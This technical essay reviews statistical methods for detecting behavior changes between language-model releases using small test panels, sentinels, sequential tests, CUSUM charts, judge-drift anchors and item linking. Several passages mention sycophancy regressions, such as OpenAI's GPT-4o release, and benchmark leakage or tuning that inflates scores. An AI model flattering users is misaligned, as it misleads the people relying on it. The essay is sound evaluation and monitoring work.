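In the remaining case, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower performance, which it accepted until users objected. No panel can prevent this kind of mistake, because Anthropic had measured the change and misjudged it. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports a similar case, in which OpenAI knowingly accepted worse writing in exchange for technical gains.

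### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of unusual sessions

After GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July 2026, users exhausted their usage limits unexpectedly fast, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports. A pass-or-fail score would not show this problem. According to Xu and Wu, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said on July 29 that before the launch the team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases in the long tail where usage was substantially higher.

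Xu and Wu cite this remark as an example of what averages hide, but it concerns how much the model consumed rather than its accuracy. Their own token counts show the same pattern on a small scale. On the instruction-following test, Sol's median token use per request was 13 percent higher than GPT-5.5's, and its 95th percentile was 68 percent higher. On the graduate-level questions, both figures were lower for Sol. Someone who recorded only the median, or only the second benchmark, would have missed the large increase at the 95th percentile.

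A larger panel helps somewhat here because a small sample has very few runs in its tail. With 100 runs, only five lie above the 95th percentile. But the kind of session matters more. Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) lists OpenAI's mid-July fixes, which reduced the maximum amount of text in a session from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort, and corrected a tendency to start too many helper agents at high effort settings. Single questions at medium effort, such as those Xu and Wu asked, would not have revealed a problem with long sessions or helper agents. The evaluator would have needed long agent tasks at the settings heavy users choose, and a record of what each task consumed.

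### Compressed panels as early warnings

Defenders of compressed panels can reply that a small panel is worth running as an early warning, even though it misses some kinds of change, and that fuller tests come later.

This is a good reply when the alternative is to run nothing. A team that can afford the full benchmark only once a month may be able to run a tenth of it every three days. Some faults come and go, like the misrouting at Anthropic, and frequent small tests on the live service have a better chance of catching them than one large test that may fall on a day when everything works. The reply also holds for broad changes. If an update makes a model worse at most things, nearly any reasonable subset will show it, and the compressed panel will show it sooner and for less money.

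A compressed panel can mislead when people base a decision on the absence of an alarm. Suppose 30 percent of updates contain a harmful change, and a panel raises an alarm for 60 percent of those updates and 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the panel raises no alarm, the chance that the update is harmful falls from 30 percent to about 15 percent. That is useful information, but hardly enough to justify skipping further tests if the harm would be serious. If the panel has no item on the harmful behavior, it will raise an alarm equally often for both kinds of update, so the chance of harm is still 30 percent when there is no alarm.

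When a compressed panel detects no change, an evaluator can't tell whether the model's behavior stayed the same or changed in a way the panel missed. A panel with an overall detection rate of 60 percent might almost always detect losses in math and coding but never detect a change in sycophancy. An evaluator can still use the panel to stop a bad update early, but still needs separate tests for the behaviors it leaves out.

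The fuller tests also have to exist. OpenAI's deployment process had no later test for sycophancy to run after an early warning, and the testers' unease, which was such a warning, did not stop the release. For Claude Code's length limits, Anthropic had broader evaluations available and found the loss once it ran them. If it had routinely run them after the smaller set and before release, the smaller set's failure to detect the loss would have done little harm.

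## Composing a panel and testing it on known changes

A panel can combine several rules for choosing items, because each rule misses something that another would catch. The example below divides 400 runs per release among four kinds of items from a bank of 3,000.

| Part | Items × repeats | Runs | What it detects at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative items | 40 × 3 | 120 | A shift of 0.48 logits in the chosen trait |
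| Stratified items | 60 × 2 | 120 | A change of 11 points across these items, or 28 points in a group of ten |
| Sentinels | 100 × 1 | 100 | Total failure on 3% of the pool of possible sentinels |
| Fresh random items | 60 × 1 | 60 | A change of 18 points across the whole bank |

Where the earlier formula for the smallest detectable change applies, these figures come from it, with the same invented values (a noise variance of 0.10 per run and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the true changes across items). They assume as many runs of the old version as of the new one. For the fixed parts, those runs already exist from the previous release. The random items are new each time, so the evaluator has to either run them on the old version too, which adds 60 runs, or keep the old version's results for the whole bank.

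### What each part can and cannot detect

The 40 informative items have a discrimination of 1.5 and pass probabilities near one half. On these items, a shift of 0.48 logits moves the pass rate by about 18 points. On ordinary items, with a discrimination of 1 and a noise variance of 0.10, the same shift moves it by about 5 points. A random sample would need about 750 items, run once on each version, to detect a 5-point change. The informative items detect the same shift with 120 runs, but only if the whole trait moves. If the evaluator splits the items between two traits, the detectable shift in each rises to 0.68 logits. If the calibration overstated the discriminations and the true value is 1, the detectable shift for a single trait rises to 0.72 logits.

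This part is poor at detecting gains on some items that cancel losses on others. Three repeats are too few to show that any single item changed, and the average squared change can be reliably distinguished from noise only if a typical item's pass probability moves by about 33 percentage points.

The stratified items cover different kinds of use, such as subjects, languages, long answers and tool calls. With six groups of ten items, a group's score has to rise or fall by 28 points to trigger an alarm reliably, or by 35 points once the evaluator corrects for testing six groups. These items can therefore reveal a large drop in a broad skill but not a small one. Running 120 items once, instead of 60 items twice, would detect a slightly smaller average change across items like these (12.5 points instead of 13.5), but the second repeat is still worthwhile because it supplies the noise baseline.

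Tasks that exposed failures developers have since fixed are good candidates for the 100 sentinels, once new versions pass them reliably. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core workflows and past failures, run automatically after any change to the model, prompt templates or retrieval system. The earlier rule reruns each failed sentinel ten times and raises an alarm after two more failures. If sentinels normally fail 1 percent of the time, the evaluator should plan for about 10 extra runs per release. This check will nearly always miss a single sentinel that starts failing 10 percent of the time, but it has a 93 percent chance of raising an alarm if all 100 do.

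The 60 random items have a 95 percent chance of including at least one item on any behavior that makes up 5 percent of the bank, and a 45 percent chance for a behavior that makes up 1 percent. But one more item changing its result would be weak evidence of a change in behavior, since two identical versions would disagree on about 12 of the 60. The random items are mainly a check on the fixed ones. If the fixed items look stable while the random ones get clearly worse, the fixed items are missing a change.

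Testing each part separately raises the overall chance of a false alarm. The sentinel rule adds less than half a percentage point to that chance. If the other three parts each use a 1.5 percent threshold instead of 5 percent, the overall chance stays at or below 5 percent, but the smallest detectable changes grow by about 17 percent.

The right split between random items and sentinels depends on which changes the evaluator is most worried about missing. Using all 400 runs on random items would lower the smallest detectable change across the bank from 18 to 7 points. However, 400 random items would include only about 13 percent of the possible sentinels, so the panel would usually miss a dangerous failure confined to a few items.

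### Weighting a random sample

Suppose each of the N items in the bank has a known probability πᵢ of entering the sample. Let dᵢ be the new version's result on item i minus the old version's. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimate* of the average change across the bank is

D̂ = (1/N) Σ dᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers only the items drawn. An item with a one-in-fifty chance of selection counts fifty times if it is drawn, so its expected contribution over all possible draws is exactly dᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased whichever items changed and however little the new version resembles past models. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) gives this estimator for samples with unequal selection probabilities. Every item must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for an item that the evaluator could never have drawn.

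The fixed parts can also contribute to the estimate for the full bank. Their 200 items have a selection probability of 1, and each of the other 2,800 has a probability of 60/2,800, or about 0.021. Summing the weighted changes gives an unbiased estimate, even though the fixed items are unrepresentative.

Unequal selection probabilities let the evaluator measure important behaviors more precisely. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 items concern safety, and the evaluator draws 30 of those and 30 of the rest. Each safety item then has a weight of 10 and each other item a weight of 90. If the new version passes six fewer safety items and the rest show no net change, the unweighted average falls by 10 points. The weighted estimate falls by 6 × 10/3,000, or 2 points, which is correct if safety scores fell by 20 points, since safety items make up a tenth of the bank. Compared with equal probabilities, this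 design raises the standard error for the whole bank from 6.3 points to 8.1, but lowers it for the safety items alone from about 20 points to 9.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. With a standard error of 6.3 points, its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 12 points in each direction.

### Using past results without trusting them

Past results can narrow that interval without introducing bias. The *difference estimator* starts from a prediction mᵢ for every item and uses the sample to correct the predictions' average error:

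estimated score = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum covers the whole bank, the second covers only the items drawn, and yᵢ is the new version's result on item i. The AIPW estimator described earlier is the special case in which every item is equally likely to be drawn. The evaluator has to make the predictions without using the new results.

Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can increase its variance. Suppose the new version passes 65 percent of the bank and the evaluator already knows the old version's average. With 60 random items, the new version's plain pass rate has a standard error of 6.2 points. Using a single old run of each item as the prediction gives 6.3, slightly worse than using no prediction. Using the old version's true pass probabilities would give 4.8 and lower the smallest detectable change to 13.5 points. Few teams can repeat a whole bank often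 enough to know those probabilities, but an average over several past versions, or a fitted IRT model, may come close.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. The best combinations cut the variance about tenfold on one dataset, fivefold on another and not at all on a third. The difference estimator was sometimes substantially worse than a plain average when it used the classifier's raw confidence scores, but never worse when it used scores calibrated against real results.

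The recommended method is to group items by predicted performance and sample each group in proportion to its size. This is simpler than the difference estimator and gave about the same gain, and combining the two added almost nothing. Giving more runs to groups with more variable results can help further, but it can do worse than simple random sampling if the evaluator misjudges the variability. That is a real risk with a new version, because it may have different weaknesses from the old one.

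Skipping items that are unlikely to get worse would reduce testing further, but nobody can reliably identify them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tried to predict regressions in five pairs of open models. On MMLU-Pro, among items the old version was known to have answered correctly, the new version's confidence separated regressions from other items with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 (0.5 is chance). Across all items, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.63, and on a set of math problems it was 0.51 to 0.63. The evaluator also has to run the new version to get this signal.

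### When to run more tests

A panel result can show a clear change, rule out any change large enough to matter, or be inconclusive. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for partial runs that compare two agents. Under this rule, an evaluator can conclude that one agent is better by a required margin, conclude that it isn't, seek more evidence, or abstain.

Abstaining is common. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, an earlier paper by Huang, replayed completed benchmarks as if they had stopped early. A partial run counted as sufficient if it rarely contradicted the full result, covered every task group and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. Meeting this standard when judging which of two agents scored higher took 15 percent of the tasks on AppWorld, 25 percent on tau-bench and 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95 percent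 was not enough. With a quarter of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, wrong conclusions were rare, but only because the rule left 94 percent of comparisons undecided.

On tau-bench, running only the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 12 percent as much as running all of them, but it never covered the required domains and sometimes led to the wrong conclusion.

These comparisons involved different agents, and successive versions of the same agent may be harder to tell apart. An evaluator should therefore decide before the release what action to take for each possible panel result.

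| Panel result | Next step |
|---|---|
| A sentinel fails repeatedly | Someone reads the answers before the release goes ahead |
| A trait or group shifts | Run all the bank's items on that trait or group |
| Only the random items shift | Run the full bank, since the fixed items may be missing the change |
| No alarm, but a harmful change is still plausible | Run the full benchmark if the release is important |
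| No alarm, and the intervals exclude harmful changes | Accept the result for the behaviors tested |

The evaluator should estimate the size of a change from the follow-up runs alone, because the results that triggered the alarm are likely to exaggerate it. If the full bank takes 3,000 runs and one release in five requires it, the average is 1,000 runs per release, including the panel.

People should also read some answers when there is no alarm. If an update visibly changes the tone of 15 percent of answers, a reader who compares 20 random pairs of old and new answers has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one example. The scoring rule might never record the change. Readers need to be able to delay a release based on their impressions, which OpenAI's testers could not do in the GPT-4o case.

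### Replaying past releases

An evaluator can test whether a panel detects change by applying it to past releases that have full results. The evaluator chooses the items and alarm threshold without looking at those releases, draws the panel's runs from the stored results, and counts how often the alarm is right.

The archive that Xu and Wu published makes such a test possible, and their simulated single runs already allow a small one. Applying McNemar's test to the gains and losses in those runs raises an alarm at the 5 percent level in three of the nine comparisons:

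| Upgrade | Benchmark | Gains | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | 14 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | 42 | 19 | 0.005 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | 25 | 47 | 0.01 |

The test misses the other six, although at least 12 percent of the items had reliably changed in every comparison. One of the three alarms was also partly luck, because the single runs greatly overstated the IFBench gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. One draw gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate, but anyone with the archive can repeat the test with thousands of draws and compare different panels.

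The evaluator can use the same archive to estimate the false-alarm rate by splitting one version's 50 runs of each item into two sets and comparing them as if they came from two versions. This estimate leaves out changes in the service from one week to the next, so a few reruns on later dates would make it more realistic.

Successive comparisons share a version, so a held-out version pair may not be independent of the pair used to select items. If an evaluator selects items that changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and then tests them on the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol, using the same GPT-5.5 runs for both steps will create false reversals through regression to the mean.

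The main limitation is that three versions provide only two successive updates, and one vendor's updates may resemble each other. Cacioli's two pairs of open models add a little variety, but testing hundreds of items on the same update still can't show how well a panel would work on the next one.

### Injecting known changes

Evaluators can also create changed versions on purpose. Software developers do this in *mutation testing*, which inserts small faults into a program and measures the share that the tests catch. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the idea to agents, whose behavior depends on code, prompts, tool settings, the choice of model and the text available to the model.

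For a monitoring panel, three kinds of change are especially useful:

- Light fine-tuning on one behavior, such as agreeing with users, imitates a side effect of training.
- Quantization imitates a host that tries to save memory and tends to cause small losses across many tasks.
- An altered system prompt can make answers shorter, more cautious or more flattering, and it works on closed models too.

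The evaluator should test each change at several strengths, as in TinyChange, to find the weakest one that the panel usually detects. Applying an altered prompt to only a tenth of requests would imitate a routing fault. A person should check that the injected behavior appears, since failing to detect a system prompt that had no effect isn't a fault in the panel.

Real prompt changes made by developers are valuable because they are messier than invented ones. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) used two revisions of the prompt for mini-SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software. A change to the instructions for submitting work lowered the share of solved tasks from 56.4 to 50.6 percent. The other revision replaced text commands with tool calls and raised the share from 37.8 to 62.4 percent, but performance still fell on 12 of 60 groups of tasks.

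The evaluator should hold out whole behaviors as well as versions. If the person who builds the panel knows the test will involve flattery, the panel will contain items on flattery. Someone else should therefore choose the injected changes after the panel is final. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) did something similar for a checker that looks for information lost when conversations pass between model providers' interfaces. After the checker's rules were fixed, AI agents that could not see the checker wrote new test cases from the providers' specifications. It caught 95 of 125 faults (76 percent, 95 percent interval 68 to 83) and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 permitted changes (2 percent, 95 percent interval 0.6 to 7).

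Panel studies should report their results in this form, with a threshold set in advance and separate detection rates for each behavior. An overall AUC is less useful because it averages over all thresholds. The 100 algebra questions that Chauvin and colleagues tested on TinyChange had an AUC of 0.878. If the test statistic were normally distributed with equal variance for changed and unchanged models, that AUC would correspond to detecting only about half the changes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The actual detection rate depends on the mix of large and small changes.

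Estimating the false alarm rate reliably also takes many trials. Even if no false alarms occur, the evaluator needs about 60 independent comparisons of unchanged versions to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent.

### Regression-test selection and the evidence so far

For decades, software engineers have studied how to choose which tests to rerun after a code change. The classic methods trace which tests use the modified code. A *safe* method keeps every test that could reveal a fault caused by the change, given certain assumptions.

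This kind of tracing isn't possible with language models. Retraining alters most or all of a model's weights, and She and Lin point out that one can't tell directly from a change to an agent which benchmark questions it will affect. Tracing can still help when only a tool changes, since tasks that never call the tool are less likely to be affected. Even then, a new description of the tool in the prompt could affect every task.

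Without tracing, choosing tests requires judgment. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding agents, finds that most use a language model to pick existing tests relevant to a code change. These agents can miss regressions when the model leaves out a relevant test, and can reject correct changes when it includes an irrelevant one. An evaluator who picks panel items by guessing what an update might break also risks missing regressions.

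CASPER is the closest attempt to apply regression-test selection to changes in models and prompts. It divides 500 software-repair tasks into 52 to 60 groups with similar behavior, runs one to four tasks from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. Muse and colleagues tested it on two model changes and two prompt changes, each time training its classifier on the other three. The classifier found 66 to 88 percent of the regressed groups, and 69 to 85 percent of the groups it flagged had regressed. Its rankings beat random order by 8 to 49 percent on a measure of how early the regressed groups appeared.

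These results are encouraging but probably too favorable. Muse and colleagues balanced the data so that half the groups had regressed, whereas only 7 of 52 regressed in the move from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus. At the same error rates, only about a quarter of the groups flagged in that update would be real regressions. They also ran each task only once per version and counted a group as regressed if it had even one more failure than before. In most groups, almost all tasks passed or almost all failed under the old version, so rerunning that version could make some of the passing groups look worse. All four test cases involved a real change, so we can't tell from them how often this would happen.

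Very few studies have tested small panels for detecting change. Most of the work surveyed in *Are We Testing Too Much?* tries to recover a full score or ranking, as do She and Lin. Chauvin and colleagues injected changes but tested only one narrow set of questions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured detection only for changes in caution. None of these studies holds out both whole version pairs and whole behaviors and reports missed changes and false alarms. The 400-run panel above is also untested, and its detection rates are calculations that a replay could prove wrong.

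## Keeping a panel valid over many releases

A panel has to last for years to show how a model's behavior changes over many updates. In that time, repeated testing produces false alarms, small losses can build up unnoticed, and items stop being informative as models learn to pass them.

### Many behaviors and many releases

If a panel tests 20 behaviors separately, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, an unchanged model will trigger at least one alarm 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming independent tests). With 100 behaviors the figure is over 99 percent, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out.

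The evaluator can split the 5 percent among the behaviors and test each at 0.25 percent, but this makes small changes much harder to detect. A less strict remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Xu and Wu did this for their items with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For 20 behaviors, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with 0.05 × k/20. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and counts that behavior, and every behavior with a smaller p-value, as changed.

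Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the other 16 are above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first three behaviors count as changed. Testing each behavior at 0.0025 would have flagged only the first.

The procedure also limits the chance of any alarm on an unchanged model to 5 percent per release, but over 20 such releases the chance of at least one alarm is again 64 percent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, address this problem for programs that repeatedly edit themselves. They give each round its own error level and cap the sum of the levels at the total error they will tolerate. With a total of 5 percent, release n could get 0.05/(n(n + 1)), which is 2.5 percent for the first release and 0.045 percent for the tenth. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) instead controls the false discovery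 rate over a series of tests when the number of tests isn't known in advance.

For most panels, a constant false-alarm rate of 5 percent per release is good enough. An alarm leads to further tests, and one unnecessary follow-up every 20 releases adds little work. A stricter limit makes sense if every alarm blocks a release.

### Small losses that add up

On the earlier panel of 100 items with ten repeats each, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a difference above 2.8 points triggers an alarm. Suppose each of eight updates lowers the pass rate on these items by 1 point. Each comparison with the previous version then has only about an 11 percent chance of triggering an alarm, even though the last version is 8 points worse than the original. If the evaluator compares each version with the original instead, the chance is about 80 percent at the fourth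 update and almost 100 percent at the eighth.

Real changes can add up or reverse over successive releases. Xu and Wu tested GPT models on 41 literature and arts questions, and scores rose 4.0 points in one upgrade and 4.2 in the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 upgrades from one generation of open chat models to the next, using trust benchmarks. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points, and nearly half of the changes were declines.

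The evaluator therefore needs to compare each release with both the previous version and a fixed reference. The first comparison shows which update caused a change, and the second shows how much change has accumulated. A good reference is a version that the team has examined closely and found acceptable. The team should replace it only when it deliberately accepts a new standard of behavior, because if every release became the reference, the two comparisons would be the same. When the team does replace the reference, it should record the total change up to that point.

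### Cumulative-sum charts

A single small loss that persists can also escape notice, because no one comparison is convincing. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954, adds up the evidence over successive runs of the panel:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − K)

Here xₜ is the pass rate on run t, μ₀ is the reference version's pass rate, and S starts at zero. The allowance K stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold H. A second chart with the sign of (μ₀ − xₜ) reversed detects gains. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes the convention of setting K and H as multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the pass rate when nothing has changed.

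For 100 items with ten repeats, σ is about 1 point. With K at 0.5 points and H at 4 points, if an update causes a lasting 1.5-point drop in the pass rate, S grows by about 1 point per run and exceeds H after about five runs. An unchanged model triggers a false alarm about once in 340 runs, compared with once in 20 if each run is tested separately at the 5 percent level.

These figures assume the evaluator knows μ₀ almost exactly. If the estimate is 1 point too high, the error has the same effect on the chart as a permanent 1-point loss, and an unchanged model triggers the alarm after about eight runs. The reference version therefore needs many more runs than a routine check. CUSUM charts are better suited to weekly checks of a hosted model than to major releases, since five releases may take a year.

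### Checking after every run

Checking the results after every run raises the false alarm rate, as it does in adaptive tests. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common monitoring rule that repeats an ordinary significance test at every new observation. The rule raised an alarm on 75 percent of the score streams in which nothing changed.

*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, explain them as a series of bets. Suppose an evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and looks only at results on which the old and new versions disagree. Each time, the evaluator bets half of the money that the new version did worse. The money grows by half if the new version did worse and shrinks by half if it did better. If both outcomes are equally likely, the money doesn't grow on average,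 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks.

Eight losses in a row would reach this threshold (1.5⁸ ≈ 26), and so would 13 losses and 3 gains. A one-sided test with the number of disagreements fixed in advance needs only five losses in a row. Reaching the threshold here takes more evidence because testing can stop at any time.

Zhou and colleagues combine four such tests to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by less than a chosen tolerance. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level no matter when the evaluator stops testing. This guarantee covers only one update, so a long series of updates still needs a rule to limit the total error.

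### When the rest of the setup changes

The model is only one part of what a panel measures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists retrieval systems, tools and refusal policies among the other parts that may drift. If an evaluator compares today's results with scores recorded a year ago, drift in any of these can look like a change in the model.

Running the old version again alongside the new one removes most of this problem. Both versions are then tested with the same judge, prompts, tools and web pages, and mixing their runs in random order means any disturbance is spread across both. Kaplan notes that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions, though the judge will still miss a change that lies entirely in its blind spots. Reusing old scores takes fewer runs but requires stronger assumptions. Wang and colleagues reuse scores in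 their self-editing programs, and their guarantee requires each recorded score to equal the current one.

Changing the judge can affect scores as much as changing the model. When Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores moved by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the average changes Xu and Wu measured between GPT versions were no larger.

Li's method for detecting such a change uses *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades them at regular intervals. Because the answers and the human grades never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones means the judge has changed. A betting test on this gap detected the new judge in all 60 trials. A Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM chart, kept false alarms within its limit but detected the change only 8 percent of the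 time. Li had to tune it on separate streams, so other settings might do better.

When the anchors and the product's scores trigger alarms at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge. The product may have gotten worse too, so the evaluator should regrade both versions' answers with the same judge before dismissing the product alarm.

Once the provider retires the old version, the evaluator can no longer rerun it but can still regrade its answers if the evaluator saved them in full, as Xu and Wu did, and not just the scores. Regrading corrects for a changed judge but not for a changed tool or website. To detect those changes, the evaluator can run an unchanged open model on its own hardware through the same tasks each time. If the open model's results change, something other than the monitored model has changed.

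The evaluator can also compare each version with its successor while both are available and add up the differences, but the errors accumulate. If both versions are run afresh at each step and each step has a standard error of 1.4 points, the total after four updates has a standard error of 2.8 points. A large final run before the retirement date is therefore worthwhile.

### Items that models outgrow

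Before their main study, Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks for items that could still reveal a change. They drew 30 random items from each and ran every item ten times on each of three current GPT models. They then counted the items that at least one model passed between 10 and 90 percent of the time. The table shows the ten benchmarks with complete results.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items with an intermediate pass rate, out of 30 |
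|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 2 |
| SuperGPQA hard | Knowledge | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Knowledge | 8 |
| SuperGPQA | Knowledge | 13 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 11 |
| OlymMATH | Mathematics | 16 |
| Omni-MATH hard | Mathematics | 21 |
| IFEval++ | Instruction following | 3 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 8 |
| IFBench | Instruction following | 17 |

At these rates, a random panel of 100 items would contain about 7 informative items if drawn from MMLU-Pro and about 70 if drawn from Omni-MATH hard. The rates come from only 30 items per benchmark, so the true shares could be quite different. The count also leaves out items that one model always fails and another always passes, even though these show a change as clearly as any item can.

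A benchmark with a low count can still supply sentinels. *GIM* (2026) uses fitted difficulties and discriminations to decide which items to retire. For a panel, a simple rule is to remove an item from the informative part once several successive versions have passed it on every repeat, and then decide whether to keep it as a sentinel.

Safety tests also become less informative with age. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that successive GPT models produced less and less toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, an older dataset. But when they tested a single version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on several datasets, the newer datasets revealed much more harmful output. The good result on the old dataset was therefore weak evidence of safety, although a comparison involving only one model can't show that newer models were more harmful. The researchers suggest that old test items either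 leak into training data or become too easy.

### Item drift and linking

Removing and adding items makes old and new scores hard to compare, especially if some of the remaining items have changed in difficulty relative to the others.

A test item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test takers from two groups have the same ability but different chances of passing it. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for DIF on a chemistry test that students and chatbots passed at similar rates overall. On one question, 43 percent of students and 92 percent of chatbot runs were right. On another, 66 percent of students and 24 percent of chatbot runs were right.

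The Mantel–Haenszel method detects differential item functioning (DIF) by sorting test takers into bands of similar ability and comparing the two groups' odds of passing within each band. An overall odds ratio below 1.5 counts as negligible DIF, and one of 2 or more as large. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared other model families with Llama models and found moderate or large DIF on 42.9 percent of MMLU items for Mixtral, 44.9 percent for Solar and 30.2 percent for Yi. Item difficulties estimated on one model family may therefore be a poor guide when a product switches to another family.

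*Item parameter drift* is DIF between two points in time. Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*, point out that response data alone can't separate drift from a change in ability. If every item became easier by the same amount, the results would look exactly like a rise in ability. Researchers usually assume that most items did not drift and use the items common to both tests to put the tests on one scale, which is called *linking*.

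Suppose an evaluator calibrates an old panel on older models and a new panel on newer ones, setting the models' average ability to zero each time. The newer models are stronger, so the five items the panels share get lower difficulties in the second calibration.

| Common item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
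| 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 2.1 |

Four of the five items suggest adding about 0.6 to every value on the new scale. Item 5 has become much easier relative to the others, perhaps because it leaked into training data. The mean of the five differences is 0.9, but the median is 0.6. If the old version had an ability of 0.8 on the old scale and the new version has 0.4 on the new one, linking by the median gives a gain of 0.2, while linking by the mean gives 0.5.

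Engels and colleagues compared several linking methods in simulations. When drift made items easier or harder overall, methods that reduce the influence of outlying items did well. The worst methods included fitting both time points together as if nothing had drifted and holding the old item values fixed. An evaluator who scores a new version with old item values is using that last method, so a few leaked items can inflate the version's estimated ability.

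The assumption that most items did not drift is plausible for a single upgrade. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, between 54 and 80 percent of items were practically unchanged. The assumption becomes less safe over many upgrades. The evaluator should report drifted items even when they distort the link.

Leaving out the items with the most DIF between model families can change which of two models scores higher. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF between families. On four of five benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31 to 47 percent of the cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other. Random subsets of the same size reversed 11 to 25 percent.

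The number of common items to keep depends on the size of the panel. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* cites a rule of thumb of about 20 percent for large item pools and notes that more common items generally reduce linking error. A panel of 50 items would have only ten common items under this rule, so a larger share is safer.

Evaluators can also run the same language models on both the old and the new items, whereas testing the same people on both is rarely practical. Li and colleagues used such shared models to link the parts of ATLAS's item banks. An open model with saved weights doesn't change between tests, so evaluators can run it on new items years later. The main limitation is that the available open models may be weaker than the monitored one, so their results may reveal little about its hardest items.

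### Leakage, tuning and rotation

A model can pass an item because its developer trained it on the answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-3*, cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed a hidden answer option in MMLU questions word for word more than half the time. A leaked item is worse than an uninformative one because it can show an improvement that did not happen, or the model can keep passing it when the underlying skill declines.

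Developers can also tune a model to a panel without training on it. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, warn that benchmarks increasingly serve as targets for optimization. Suppose a developer runs ten equally good candidates once each on a 100-item panel and releases the highest scorer. With a noise variance of 0.10 per run, luck alone will inflate that score by about 5 points. Rerunning the winner removes this inflation, but if the developer has made many choices based on the same items, only unseen items will show whether the gains carry over. Wang and colleagues tested on 500 fresh tasks and found that the edits their programs had accepted did raise accuracy.

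A private item bank makes both problems less likely. LLMEval-3 draws 1,000 questions at random for each evaluation from a bank of about 220,000 university-level questions. The bank has less variety than its size suggests, because Zhang and colleagues expanded it from about 78,000 original questions by rewriting them in other formats. Testing a hosted model also means sending the items to its provider, so the evaluator should at least withhold the answers and use a service whose terms forbid training on the requests.

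Draws can differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues also divide each model's score by a reference model's score on the same questions. This corrects for those differences but can't show which items a new version has started to fail.

Rotation also makes a panel less sensitive. The fixed panel of 100 items with ten repeats can detect an average change of 6.9 points across items like these. If each version gets its own random 100 items and passes about 65 percent of them, the smallest detectable change rises to about 15 points. Matching the fixed panel's sensitivity would take about 460 items per version. While the old version is still available, running it on the new items restores the paired comparison.

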